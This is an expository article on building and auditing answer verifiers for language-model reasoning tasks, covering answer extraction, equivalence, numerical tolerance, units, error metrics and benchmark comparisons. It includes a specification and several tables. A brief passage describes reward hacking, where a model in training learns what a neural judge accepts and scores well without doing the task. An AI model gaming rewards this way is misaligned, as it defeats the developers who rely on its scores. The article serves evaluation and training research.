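# Model-based answer verifiers for reasoning tasks: how to build them, where their arithmetic fails and how far to trust their verdicts

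## What an answer verifier does and where it is used

An answer verifier compares a language model's response with a reference answer and returns a verdict of correct or incorrect. The reference answer is the one the verifier's users treat as right, usually because it came with the question from an exam, a textbook or a benchmark. The response being checked, called the candidate response, is often several pages of reasoning with the answer near the end. Developers need more responses marked than people can mark by hand. In *VerifyBench*, for example, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) generated about 1.45 million responses to find 1,000 hard test cases for verifiers.

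*xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as a function $E(q, r, a_{\text{ref}})$ of the question, the response and the reference answer, which equals 1 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise. Evaluating this function takes more than comparing two pieces of text. For example, suppose a question asks for the probability of getting an even number on one roll of a fair die, and the reference answer is 1/2. A model that counts three favourable outcomes out of six and ends with "so the probability is 0.5" is correct, even though it writes the answer differently from the reference.

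A simple program may not recognize a correct answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a short reward function that looks for the last expression inside a LaTeX box (the `\boxed{}` command, which models conventionally use to mark a final answer). If there is no box, it looks for text after the words "final answer" or "answer". It then checks whether the extracted string exactly matches the reference. The die response has no box or label, so the function returns 0. Adding a box would not help, because "0.5" and "1/2" are different strings. The search pattern also excludes braces, so it would miss a boxed `\frac{1}{2}`.

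### Finding the answer, then comparing it

The program fails at two separate jobs, and Chen and colleagues' definition separates them in the same way:

$$E(q, r, a_{\text{ref}}) = \psi(\varepsilon(q, r),\, a_{\text{ref}})$$

The function $\varepsilon$ extracts the final answer by listing the candidate answers in the response, scoring each for how well it suits the question, and keeping the one with the highest score. The function $\psi$ then checks whether that answer is equivalent to the reference.

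Extracting the final answer is hard when the response is long. In one training example from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, the task is to find the only positive integer *n* for which a certain minimum is a whole number. The answer is 12, but the response also produces 289, 144 and 145 along the way. Because 145 is the value of the minimum itself, a carelessly written program could easily extract it instead. Reasoning models also switch answers partway through a response, which leaves abandoned answers in the text.

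Equivalent answers can be hard to recognize because they may be written differently. "1000" and "10³" are the same number, as are "one hundred" and "100", and "alpha" and "α" are the same symbol. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes a typical chain of checks for mathematics. The program first tidies both strings and accepts them if they match exactly. If they don't, Math-Verify, a widely used open-source library, parses each into a symbolic expression and uses a computer-algebra system to check whether the two are equal, as 0.5 and 1/2 are.

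Chen and colleagues' formula uses the question to find the answer but not to compare it with the reference. The comparison sometimes needs the question too, as an example in *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) shows. The answer 1 + 3.14 is wrong for 1 + π if the problem asks for an exact value, but may be fine if an applied problem expects a rounded π.

### Why the reference helps, and what it leaves to do

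To solve DeepSeek's problem about *n*, a model has to minimise a sum of square roots and then find which whole numbers satisfy *m*² − *n*⁴ = 289. A verifier with the reference answer only has to check that the model's answer matches it, in this case 12. Yan and colleagues measured how much the reference helps. Their benchmark, VerifyBench, has 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong response, so random guessing would score 50%. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, judged 95.8% of the responses correctly with the reference in its prompt and 78.9% without it. Eleven of the twelve models in the comparison lost between 5.6 and 19 percentage points without the reference.

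The twelfth model, Llama-3.2-1B, scored about 44% with or without a reference answer. A reference answer helps only if the model can compare a response with it, which this one apparently could not do.

Comparing a response with the reference can also require calculation. If the reference is 3072 and the response leaves its answer as 3 × 2¹⁰, the verifier has to multiply. If the response gives a speed in kilometres per hour and the reference is in metres per second, it has to convert the units. Yan and colleagues found that models often rejected correct but unsimplified expressions because they looked different from the reference, without working out whether the two were equal. Having a reference spares the verifier most of the work of solving the problem, but it still has to do some arithmetic and algebra, and its verdicts can be no better than those calculations.

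### Three kinds of verifier, and two relatives

A **rule-based verifier** is a program that extracts, normalises and compares answers without a language model. The textbook function is a crude verifier of this kind, and Math-Verify is a good one.

A **prompted judge** is a general language model that is instructed to act as a verifier but not trained for the job. Its verdicts depend heavily on the instructions. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) instructs its judge to treat the reference as authoritative, even if the judge's own attempt at the problem disagrees, and to grade only the final answer. DeepSeek's stricter prompt counts a response as correct only if it agrees with the reference "in both reasoning process and final conclusion", so a response with the right final answer but different reasoning could pass the first judge and fail the second.

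A **trained verifier** is a language model fine-tuned on labelled examples of verification. Chen and colleagues trained their xVerify models, which range from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, on 43,204 such examples and report accuracy above 95% on their own tests.

Developers often combine different kinds of verifier. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), a report on a model for Chinese schoolchildren, describes using Math-Verify when the answer is a single expression and a prompted judge for school problems whose answers take other forms. Zhao and colleagues run a set of small code modules first and call a language model only when no module returns a verdict.

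Two kinds of reward model share the answer verifier's vocabulary and are easy to confuse with it. The first scores a response without a reference, so it must in effect judge the mathematics itself. Yan and colleagues write its score as $R(q, r)$, computed from the question and the response, and an answer verifier's score as $R(q, gt, r)$, where *gt* is the reference (the "ground truth"). The second, the process reward model, scores the individual steps of a solution. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) sorts the field into outcome reward models, process reward models and rule-based rewards. An answer verifier built from a language model fits none of these neatly, because it is a learned or prompted model, like the first two, but compares the response with a known answer, like the third.

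A right answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning. In *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2024) had Llama-2 7B answer yes/no questions that require several steps of factual reasoning. It gave the right answer 59% of the time, but GPT-4, given the relevant facts, judged the reasoning valid in only 19% of those cases. Yes/no questions are an extreme case, since guessing gets half of them right. Still, an answer verifier should accept all of those responses, because it checks only the final answer. Rewarding good reasoning requires a different tool, or questions whose answers are hard to guess.

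### From string matching to trained verifiers

Standard evaluation software long relied on rules. It extracted the answer with a search pattern and compared it with the key. In their October 2024 paper, Kawabata and Sugawara still used "answer verification" to mean a task in which a model scores several candidate solutions without a reference answer and picks the best.

In January 2025 two technical reports described training reasoning models by reinforcement learning, with different kinds of verifier. DeepSeek used only rules for reasoning tasks, on the grounds that neural reward models are open to reward hacking (the model in training finds ways to score well without doing the task). *Kimi k1.5* (2025) used rules where they sufficed and, for questions with free-form answers, a trained model that predicts whether the response matches the reference, which is in effect a trained verifier.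 A month later *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compared a prompted judge with a rule-based verifier as the source of reward. The xVerify models, built to score benchmarks, were released publicly in April.

### Three uses

The oldest use is scoring benchmarks. A verifier marks each response, and the share it accepts is published as the model's score, so the verifier's errors carry over into that score. A single study may use several methods. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses exact string match for one set of trivia-style questions, Math-Verify for three mathematics sets, and Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to judge each answer YES or NO, for five other sets.

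Developers also use verifiers to filter training data. They sample many responses to each question, keep those that the verifier accepts, and train another model on them. Yeo and colleagues sampled between 32 and 256 responses per question. DeepSeek collected about 600,000 reasoning examples and used DeepSeek-V3 as a prompted judge for some of them. It had avoided neural reward models in its reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. These choices are compatible because a filter judges a fixed set of responses once, whereas a model in training keeps producing new ones and can learn what the judge accepts.

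That third use is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a name that Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, trace to the Tülu 3 training recipe. The model in training (the policy) writes several responses to each question, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then compares each reward with the average for its group. In the common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), response *i* receives the advantage

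$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

and training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 responses are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right response gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If the verifier mistakenly rejects one of the four, that response drops to −0.48, and the policy learns to avoid a correct solution. If all 16 get the same reward there is no difference to learn from, and the question contributes nothing.

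### Counting the errors

A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). The counts below are an invented example of 100 responses, 60 of which are right.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 2 | 38 | 40 |

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, 2/40 or 5%. The false-negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects, 9/60 or 15%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, 51/53 or 96%. Recall is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, 51/60 or 85%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, about 90%, and accuracy is 89%.

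When a rule-based verifier accepts an answer, it is nearly always right, but it also rejects many correct answers. In a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi report that these verifiers reach a precision of at least 0.99 in mathematics, with an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. On general science questions, recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58.

Precision also depends on who is being marked. Give the verifier in the table 1,000 responses from a weak model that is right only a tenth of the time. It will accept 85 of the 100 right answers and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, and its precision falls from 96% to 65% although the verifier has not changed at all. A measure without this defect is

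$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}$$

which statisticians know as Youden's index. For the table it is 1 − 0.05 − 0.15 = 0.80. It has a direct reading in RLVR: right responses earn an average reward of 0.85, wrong ones earn 0.05, and *J* is the gap between them, which is why it bears on how fast a policy learns. A perfect verifier has *J* = 1. One that accepts everything, rejects everything or flips a coin has *J* = 0.

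A verifier's accuracy can look reasonable even when its *J* is close to zero. Zhao and colleagues report that exact string matching averages 57.4% accuracy over four verification benchmarks. On VerifyBench, where half the responses are right, it scores 50.55%. With an even split, accuracy equals (1 + *J*)/2, so *J* is about 0.01. On the harder version of the benchmark, exact matching scores 70.76%, but it behaves almost like a program that rejects every response, which would score 70.9% because 709 of the 1,000 responses are wrong.

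## Deciding what counts as the same answer

Measuring a verifier's error rate requires deciding which responses are correct, and that depends on the question as well as the answer. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) introduces a test set called VerifierBench, which is a different benchmark from VerifyBench. One item asks for *f*(*g*(*f*(*g*(*f*(8))))), where *f* takes the square root of a number and *g* squares it. The reference answer is 2√2 and the response ends with √8. These are the same number, so the annotators marked the response correct. If the question had been "Simplify √8", the same response would be wrong, because it repeats the expression without simplifying it.

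Sometimes the question doesn't settle the matter either, and the developer has to pick a convention. Suppose the reference is 0.125 and the response gives 0.12. The judge prompt in *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data analysis, lists this pair as an example of a wrong answer, unless the reference comes with a stated tolerance. Feng, An and colleagues (2025), in *CoSineVerifier*, tell their verifier to accept numbers that agree after rounding to two decimal places, such as 2.909 for 32/11. Their rule is ambiguous for 0.12, because 0.125 lies halfway between 0.12 and 0.13. The response is wrong if 0.125 is rounded up, as most people learn at school, but right if the verifier uses Python's `round` function, which returns 0.12.

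A developer should settle such cases before anyone labels a training example. A trained verifier learns whatever convention its labels follow, and Zhao and colleagues point out that the convention then becomes part of the model's behaviour, which nobody can edit directly. If some annotators accept 0.12 and others reject it, the model learns from contradictory examples and its verdicts on borderline answers become hard to predict.

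### What xVerify's definition leaves open

Chen and colleagues' formal definition for xVerify is a good starting point because its gaps are easy to see. Its extraction function ε selects the final answer from *A*(*r*), the set of candidate answers in the response. The comparison function ψ then checks the mathematical, natural-language and symbolic parts of that answer separately against the reference, and returns 1 only if all of them match.

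For the mathematical part, ψ converts both answers to a standard form and checks that the two forms are identical. The conversion chains four normalisers:

$$\Phi^{\text{math}}_{\text{norm}} = \phi_{\text{err}} \circ \phi_{\text{syn}} \circ \phi_{\text{alg}} \circ \phi_{\text{dim}}$$

A chain of four transformations repairs minor syntax errors ($\phi_{\text{err}}$), unifies notation ($\phi_{\text{syn}}$), simplifies the algebra ($\phi_{\text{alg}}$) and makes physical units consistent ($\phi_{\text{dim}}$). A similar chain for symbols standardises character codes and fonts and applies field-specific mappings. For natural language, a function scores how closely two texts agree in meaning, and the texts match if the score reaches a threshold τ.

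The definition's only threshold applies to wording. It has no numerical tolerance, so 2.909 and 32/11, which have different standard forms, can never match. ψ doesn't take the question as input, so it cannot grade simplification exercises. The algebra normaliser turns √8 and 2√2 into the same expression even when the question asks for the simplified form. The unit normaliser can convert between kilometres and metres, but it cannot add a missing unit that appears only in the question. If a response ends before giving an answer, *A*(*r*) is empty and the extraction function has nothing to return.

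The xVerify models don't execute these functions, so the prompt and the training labels have to determine which answers count as the same. The prompt covers revised answers, equivalent formats and multiple-choice options, but it has no rule for rounding or units. Some conventions come from the training data. To create extra examples, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rewrite answers in equivalent forms, and their instructions list 2.7 × 10³ and 2700.0 as alternatives to 2700. All three are the same number, but a physics teacher who marks significant figures would object, because 2.7 × 10³ has two significant figures and 2700.0 has five.

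### Rounding and tolerance

In Zhao and colleagues' example, the response is 1 + 3.14 = 4.14 and the reference is 1 + π = 4.14159…, a difference of 0.0016, or 0.038%. A verifier would accept the response with a tolerance of 1% or after rounding to two decimals, but reject it with a tolerance of 0.01%.

The two usual ways to write a tolerance are

$$|x - g| \le \epsilon \quad \text{(absolute)} \qquad\qquad |x - g| \le b\,|g| \quad \text{(relative)}$$

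where *x* is the response's number and *g* the reference. Rounding rules look similar but behave differently. The table shows which answers four common rules accept when the reference is a length of 0.00416 metres and when it is a length of 41,600 metres.

| Rule | Accepted for 0.00416 | Accepted for 41,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute tolerance of 0.01 | −0.00584 to 0.01416 | 41,599.99 to 41,600.01 |
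| Relative tolerance of 1% | 0.00412 to 0.00420 | 41,184 to 42,016 |
| Same after rounding to two decimals | about −0.005 to 0.005 | about 41,599.995 to 41,600.005 |
| Same to three significant figures | 0.004155 to 0.004165 | 41,550 to 41,650 |

For the short length, the absolute tolerance accepts zero, negative lengths and answers three times too large. For the long one, it requires seven correct digits. If the question gave the short length as 4.16 millimetres, the same numerical tolerance would accept 4.15 to 4.17, a sensible range, so an absolute tolerance is meaningful only with its unit. Rounding to two decimals is also too loose for small values and too strict for large ones.

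Rounding can also separate two close numbers while matching two that are further apart. To two decimal places, 2.344 and 2.346 round to 2.34 and 2.35, though they differ by only 0.002, while 2.346 and 2.354 differ by 0.008 and both round to 2.35. Rounding to significant figures adjusts to the size of the answer, but unevenly. Three figures allow an error of about 0.5% around 1.01 and only 0.05% around 9.99. Subtracting one number from the other and comparing the difference with a tolerance is simpler than rounding both.

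A relative tolerance is the best default for measured or calculated quantities, but it is wrong for exact whole numbers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested a rule-based checker with a relative tolerance of 0.01% and found that it accepts 10,001 for 10,000. A relative tolerance can also be too loose for large counts, even when some error is acceptable. One reference answer in *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark on biological data, is a count of 1,374,915 cells. The benchmark allows an absolute error of 50 because reasonable analysts may filter the data in slightly different ways, but a relative tolerance of 1% would allow an error of more than 13,700.

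A relative tolerance shrinks to zero when the reference answer is zero. The grader in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) uses a relative tolerance of 5% and switches to an absolute one for zero. It also converts between Celsius and Kelvin. Temperatures need an absolute tolerance because 5% of 20 °C is 1 degree, but 5% of the same temperature in kelvin (293 K) is almost 15 degrees. A grader that compares in kelvin with a 5% tolerance would accept 34 °C for 20 °C.

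The tolerance has to be larger than the differences that legitimate rounding produces and smaller than the mistakes the verifier is supposed to catch. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) applies this rule to radiotherapy calculations, with relative tolerances between 0.5% and 2% depending on the task. Nusrat tested the tolerances against 97 mistakes that a physicist could plausibly make. For example, leaving out a correction for distance raises the machine setting by 3.0%, which the task's 1% tolerance catches but a 5% tolerance would have missed.

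Many judge prompts don't specify a numerical tolerance. The prompt in *StudyBench* (2026), a physics and astronomy benchmark, allows "acceptable tolerances" and "reasonable rounding" without setting a limit for either, so each judge model has to choose its own. Models can be stricter than people about such differences. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), model judges rejected answers that differed from the textbook only by normal rounding or unit conversion, including a correctly calculated 9.361 yards. Showing them the reference didn't help in these cases, because they already had the physics right but lacked a rule for how close an answer had to be.

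Fixed tolerances can be too strict as well. *PhysMent* (2026), another physics benchmark, starts with a strict matcher and then regrades responses that fall into classes defined in advance. One class contains 35 responses that used the correct formula but fell outside the tolerance because of rounding. Defining the classes in advance is good practice, but the regrading only turns fails into passes, so it cannot correct false positives.

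*SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a benchmark of factual questions, writes the accepted range into the reference answer. For example, 8,282 becomes "8282 (acceptable range: anything between 8199 and 8365)", which is about 1% either way. The width varies with the type of question. An earlier version told the judge to check numbers to the last significant figure of the reference. Now the judge doesn't have to decide what is close enough, and anyone who disagrees with a range can see it and change it.

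Without such a range, a verdict can depend on the judge's prompt and on how the judge rounds. Liu and colleagues' appendix gives three prompts for judges that reason before answering. Two accept numbers that match "when rounded appropriately", and the third allows a tolerance of 1%. If the reference is 250 and the response is 252, the 1% rule accepts it, while the rounding rule accepts it to two significant figures and rejects it to three. They removed numerical answers with unclear thresholds from VerifierBench, along with proofs and open-ended questions. This makes the labels more reliable, but a high score on VerifierBench is therefore little evidence that a verifier can judge numbers that nearly match.

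### Simplification, alternatives and several parts

The rule for unsimplified answers needs to depend on what the question asks for. Liu and colleagues accept any equivalent form unless the question asks for simplification or a particular format. The xVerify prompt has no such exception and tells the model to accept any mathematically equivalent answer, so √8 would be marked correct even if the question were to simplify √8.

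When a reference lists several answers, it can also be unclear whether a response must give all of them or only one. Suppose a question asks for an integer whose square is 49 and the reference lists 7 and −7. A response of 7 is correct, and Liu and colleagues would accept it because the question doesn't ask for every possibility. Feng and colleagues' prompt would reject it because it requires a response to match all the non-equivalent answers listed. If the question were "Find all integers whose square is 49", both rules would correctly reject 7 alone. The reference needs a label showing whether one answer is enough.

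A response can also hedge by listing alternatives. A model that answers "7 or 8" is more likely to include the right number than one that gives a single number. Nusrat fails any response that gives a range or a list of alternatives. This rule works because each of Nusrat's questions has a single numerical answer, but it would be wrong for a question that asks for an interval. For intervals, Liu and colleagues also require the endpoints to match, so 0 < *x* < 1 is wrong if the reference is 0 < *x* ≤ 1.

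When a question has several parts, most of these verifiers require every part to be right, but they differ on where the parts may appear and in what order. Liu and colleagues accept a response that answers each part somewhere in its reasoning, even if it never collects the answers at the end. A program that reads only the last boxed answer would reject that response. Feng and colleagues accept the parts in any order unless the question specifies one. This works for the two roots of an equation, but if a question asks for a mass and a speed, a response that swaps the two numbers and gives no labels or units would pass.

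Multiple-choice answers are hard to judge when the letter and the text don't match. If a response gives the correct letter followed by the text of another option, Chen and colleagues go by the text and mark it incorrect. Feng and colleagues' prompt accepts either the correct letter or the correct text, so it could mark the same response correct.

These cases are common enough to matter. Feng and colleagues collected about 63,000 responses on which verifier models disagreed, then used language models to sort the responses by type of error. Incomplete answers made up 16.0%, rounding and interval endpoints 7.8%, and simplification 2.9%.

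### Missing and mismatched units

Feng and colleagues are very lenient about units in their prompt. They tell the verifier to ignore units when it checks a mathematical expression, give "16" and "16km" as a matching pair, and later repeat that a correct number without units is correct. They also tell it to convert between units when necessary. These two instructions conflict when the response has the wrong unit, such as 16 miles for 16 km.

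Zhao and colleagues accept a bare number under narrower conditions. One of their code modules accepts it if the question fixes the unit and the response ends with a single number, and otherwise leaves the case to the language model. In their example, the question asks for a torque in newton metres and the reference is 6.79 N·m, so the module accepts a response of 6.79.

The table applies three policies to a reference of 16 km. The first column follows the instruction to ignore units literally.

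| Response | Ignore units | Allow a bare number if the question fixes the unit | Always require a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "16", and the question asks for kilometres | accept | accept | reject |
| "16", and the question names no unit | accept | reject | reject |
| "16 miles" | accept | reject | reject |
| "16,000 m" | reject | accept | accept |

If the correct answer is 16 km, a verifier that ignores units will accept "16 miles", which is almost 26 km, and reject "16,000 m", which is correct. Zhao and colleagues' condition prevents most of these errors, but a wrong answer can still get through if the response leaves out its unit. If a model misinterprets the problem and gets 16 metres but writes only "16", the verifier cannot detect the mistake. Requiring a unit exposes that mistake, but it also rejects many responses that any teacher would accept.

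The right policy on units depends on what the question tests. *Enhancing Large Language Models for Automated Homework Assessment in Undergraduate Circuit Analysis* (2025) tells its grader not to penalise missing units where the notation already implies them. In a radiotherapy calculation, the unit is part of the answer, and Nusrat asks models to write a value with its unit. The grader then converts the units.

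Unit conversion can make different quantities look equal. The gray and the sievert are both joules per kilogram, so a program that checks only dimensions would treat them as interchangeable. But the gray measures absorbed energy, and the sievert measures that energy adjusted for the biological harm of the type of radiation. One gray of alpha particles counts as 20 sieverts. Nusrat's grader distinguishes the two. A grader also needs to distinguish torque in newton metres from energy in joules, and percentages from plain numbers. The *LongDS-Bench* prompt ignores percent signs, so 0.5% can match 0.5, which is a hundred times larger.

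### Responses that break off or loop

Some responses are cut off before they finish. One in VerifierBench starts to calculate the heat lost by a falling drop of molten lead and stops in the middle of a word. Liu and colleagues label such responses "invalid", a third verdict beside correct and incorrect. The label also covers endless repetition, garbled text, refusals, and defective questions or references. It applies to 199 of the 2,817 items in VerifierBench, or 7%.

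Developers differ on how to label a response that clearly states the right answer, begins to check it, and hits the length limit. Chen and colleagues' guidelines tell annotators to ignore the unfinished check and mark the response correct. Feng and colleagues' prompt marks any cut-off response incorrect, and under Liu and colleagues' rules it would probably be invalid. Merging training data from these projects would therefore mix three labels for the same kind of response.

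A separate "invalid" label is useful when scoring a benchmark, because a high rate of cut-off responses suggests that the length limit is too low, not that the model is bad at physics. But two labels would be better, because broken responses need a different remedy from broken questions or references. A broken response should earn no reward in reinforcement learning, since otherwise training would not encourage the policy to finish its answers. The developer should remove any item with a broken question or reference, because no response to it can be marked fairly.

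### How many errors are really disagreements about the rules

Zhao and colleagues examined 80 cases in which their finished verifier disagreed with the benchmark's label, 20 from each of four benchmarks. They classified each case as a true verifier error, an ambiguous or underspecified reference, a question with several valid answers, or a probable mistake in the label or reference. Another author then reviewed each decision. Only 27 cases were true verifier errors. The other 53, or 66%, involved annotation problems or ambiguity.

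The authors were judging their own verifier and could see its verdicts, so they may have been generous to it. They also checked only disagreements, so they could not find cases where the verifier and the label were both wrong. Even so, the result changes how to read accuracy figures. Their verifier averages 93% on the four benchmarks, so it disagrees with about 7% of the labels. If only a third of those disagreements are real mistakes, its true error rate is nearer 2%, and a one-point lead over another verifier may just mean that the leading verifier follows the annotators' conventions more closely.

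### A specification to copy

The *SpatialBench* configuration stores the type and size of the tolerance next to each reference answer. The specification below does the same for the other choices. The example values are for the torque question. A 1% tolerance is a reasonable starting point for calculated quantities.

```
FOR EACH QUESTION, STORE:
  accepted answers:        6.79
  if there are several:    any one / all / all in this order
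  form:                    any equivalent / exact / simplified
  tolerance:               relative, 1%
  unit:                    N·m
  question fixes the unit: yes

FOR EVERY RESPONSE:
  1. Mark the last answer the response commits to.
  2. Convert units first. Then compare the difference with the
     tolerance, without rounding either number.
  3. Allow no tolerance for exact counts, years or identifiers.
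     Use an absolute tolerance, with its unit, for temperatures
     and for references equal to zero.
  4. Accept a number without a unit only if the question fixes
     the unit. Reject a wrong unit or a different quantity.
  5. Reject a range or a list of alternatives unless the
     question asks for one.
  6. Reject the response if any required part is missing or wrong.
  7. If the response breaks off, loops or refuses, label it
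     NO ANSWER and count it as wrong.
  8. If the question or reference is defective, label it
     BAD ITEM and remove it from scores and training.
```

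## Choosing between rules, a prompted model and a trained verifier

For mathematics problems with short answers, the evidence favours a rule-based verifier, backed by a language model that rechecks whatever the rules reject. For general science questions, rules reject roughly half of the right answers, so a model has to make most of the decisions. A prompted model is worth trying first, because small general models now match or beat several verifiers trained in 2025. Training a verifier still makes sense when it has to be very small or give millions of verdicts at low cost.

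### How Math-Verify works

Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, from a company that hosts open models and datasets, checks an answer in three steps.

1. **Find the answer.** The program tries a list of search patterns, from the most specific answer format to the most general. If a pattern matches in several places, it tries the last match first, and it keeps the first match that it can parse.
2. **Turn it into an expression.** The program repairs common LaTeX slips (`\frac13` becomes 1/3), reduces "x = 1" to 1, converts 10% to 0.1 and drops units, so that 10 cm becomes 10. It then converts the result into an expression in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra.
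3. **Compare it with the reference.** The program first checks whether the two strings or the two SymPy structures are the same, which is enough to match *a* + *b* with *b* + *a*. For numbers, it checks whether they agree to a set precision. It can also subtract one expression from the other and see whether the difference simplifies to zero, as √8 − 2√2 does. It compares sets and matrices element by element.

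Math-Verify drops units instead of converting them, so it makes the same mistakes as any verifier that ignores units. Its verdict can also depend on which of two answers is the reference. It accepts the interval (1, 2) when the reference is the inequality 1 < *x* < 2, but by default it rejects the inequality when the reference is the interval. Hugging Face chose this behaviour so that a model asked to solve an inequality cannot earn a reward by copying it from the question.

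Finding the answer in a model's response can matter as much as comparing it with the reference answer. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the average score rose by 4.66 points when the company replaced the evaluator behind its public ranking of open models and rescored 3,751 models on 1,324 difficult problems. The old evaluator looked for the answer only in a fixed sentence that began "Final answer is" and ended "I hope it is correct". DeepSeek's models almost tripled their scores because they usually put their answers in boxes, which the old evaluator couldn't extract.

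Verdicts can even depend on which software is installed. The mathematics reward in PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library uses Math-Verify if it is installed and plain string comparison otherwise, so the same training script can give different rewards on two machines.

### Rewrites that every verifier should accept

In September 2026 Xin audited four rule-based verifiers with a method that needs no human labels. Xin took 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or replacing `\frac` with `\dfrac`, which only changes the size of a fraction. Other changes, such as adding 1 to a number, always make the answer wrong. A verifier is certainly wrong if it rejects an answer whose meaning is unchanged or accepts one that was made wrong. The audit used 43 kinds of change and produced 307,420 verdicts.

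Two of the four verifiers were Math-Verify with different settings. The others were a string normaliser from DeepSeek's mathematics work and a program that tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then SymPy.

| Verifier | Accepted, of the forms it claims to handle | Accepted, of all 31,266 equivalent rewrites | Largest cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | about 87% | spaces and punctuation (50% of failures) |
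| Exact, numerical, then SymPy | 87.3% | 87.3% | unreduced fractions, which it fails to parse (52%) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 79.9% | spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | about 42% | spaces and punctuation (74%) |

The first column of percentages gives Xin's headline figures, which range from 53.8% to 95.2%. They don't all cover the same rewrites, because Xin leaves out the forms each verifier doesn't claim to handle. For example, the string normaliser's 95.2% excludes sets and unreduced fractions, all of which it rejects. The next column adds the excluded rewrites back, using Xin's counts, and there the normaliser no longer leads.

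Most of the mistakes have little to do with mathematics. Math-Verify's LaTeX setting rejected 37% of the rewrites that changed only spaces or punctuation. It accepts `\frac{1}{2}` but rejects the same fraction followed by a full stop or a new line. Developers can remove most of these errors by stripping such characters from both answers before comparing them.

These percentages probably make Math-Verify look worse than it is in normal use. According to Xin's description, each of the two settings uses one extractor, but Hugging Face recommends using both on responses. The pairs that Xin prints also lack the dollar signs or boxes that the documentation says LaTeX needs. Models don't produce all 43 kinds of rewrite equally often, as Xin points out, so the audit is better at finding faults than at estimating how many right answers a verifier will reject in practice.

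The audit also found a serious false positive. The program that ends with SymPy allows a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴ in its numerical comparison. An answer that is off by one passes if

$$1 \le 10^{-4}\,|g|, \quad \text{that is, if } |g| \ge 10{,}000$$

where *g* is the reference. The program rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers below that size and accepted all 206 at or above it. The average error rate, 16%, says little about this fault, since it depends entirely on how many large numbers the test contains. On a dataset of small integers nobody would notice the problem, and on one about populations or factorials the program would accept every near miss. The other three verifiers, including both versions of Math-Verify, rejected all the off-by-one answers.

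### Rules on real responses

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers on 8,000 model-written responses to questions from four mathematics datasets. They labelled the responses with GPT-4o, whose labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000. The figures below come from the responses of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

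Gupta and Joshi take their ranges for rule-based verifiers from this comparison. In mathematics, Math-Verify accepted 93% of the right answers, a similar program from the developers of the Qwen models accepted 92%, and a simpler one based on string matching accepted 86%. On a general science dataset, these figures fell to 47%, 58% and 35%, although precision stayed at 98% or more.

Rules reject some right answers that a person who knows the question would easily recognise as equivalent to the reference. In two of Huang and colleagues' examples, the response gives 45° for a reference of π/4, and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24 for the binomial coefficient $C_n^4$. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) also lists problems with several answers among Math-Verify's weak points.

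The recall of rule-based verifiers also falls as the models being marked get stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the harder questions that only strong models answer correctly, which tend to have more complicated answers. A rule-based verifier that was good enough for one generation of models therefore needs testing again on the next.

Language models can recognise these equivalent forms, but they also accept more wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its *J* was about 0.90. The language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a *J* of 0.50. Other models do much better, but this result is a good reason to measure both before replacing working rules with a model.

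### Trained verifiers against the judges of 2025

Chen and colleagues compared their trained xVerify models with rule-based programs, older judge models and GPT-4o. The test set has 6,122 responses from the same datasets and models as the training examples. The generalisation set has 6,468 responses from 19 models to questions from seven other datasets. Four of those models were not used to produce the training examples.

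The table gives accuracy on all questions and F1 on the mathematics questions, both as percentages. Each cell shows the figure for the test set, then the figure for the generalisation set.

| Verifier | Accuracy, all questions | F1, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 65.9 / 55.5 | 82.6 / 64.2 |
| OpenCompass rules | 79.6 / 78.2 | 79.3 / 47.2 |
| JudgeLM-33B | 51.8 / 46.0 | 44.8 / 20.3 |
| CompassJudger-1-32B | 91.7 / 92.0 | 84.1 / 72.1 |
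| GPT-4o | 96.4 / 96.2 | 95.3 / 87.9 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 97.0 / 95.9 | 95.4 / 88.3 |
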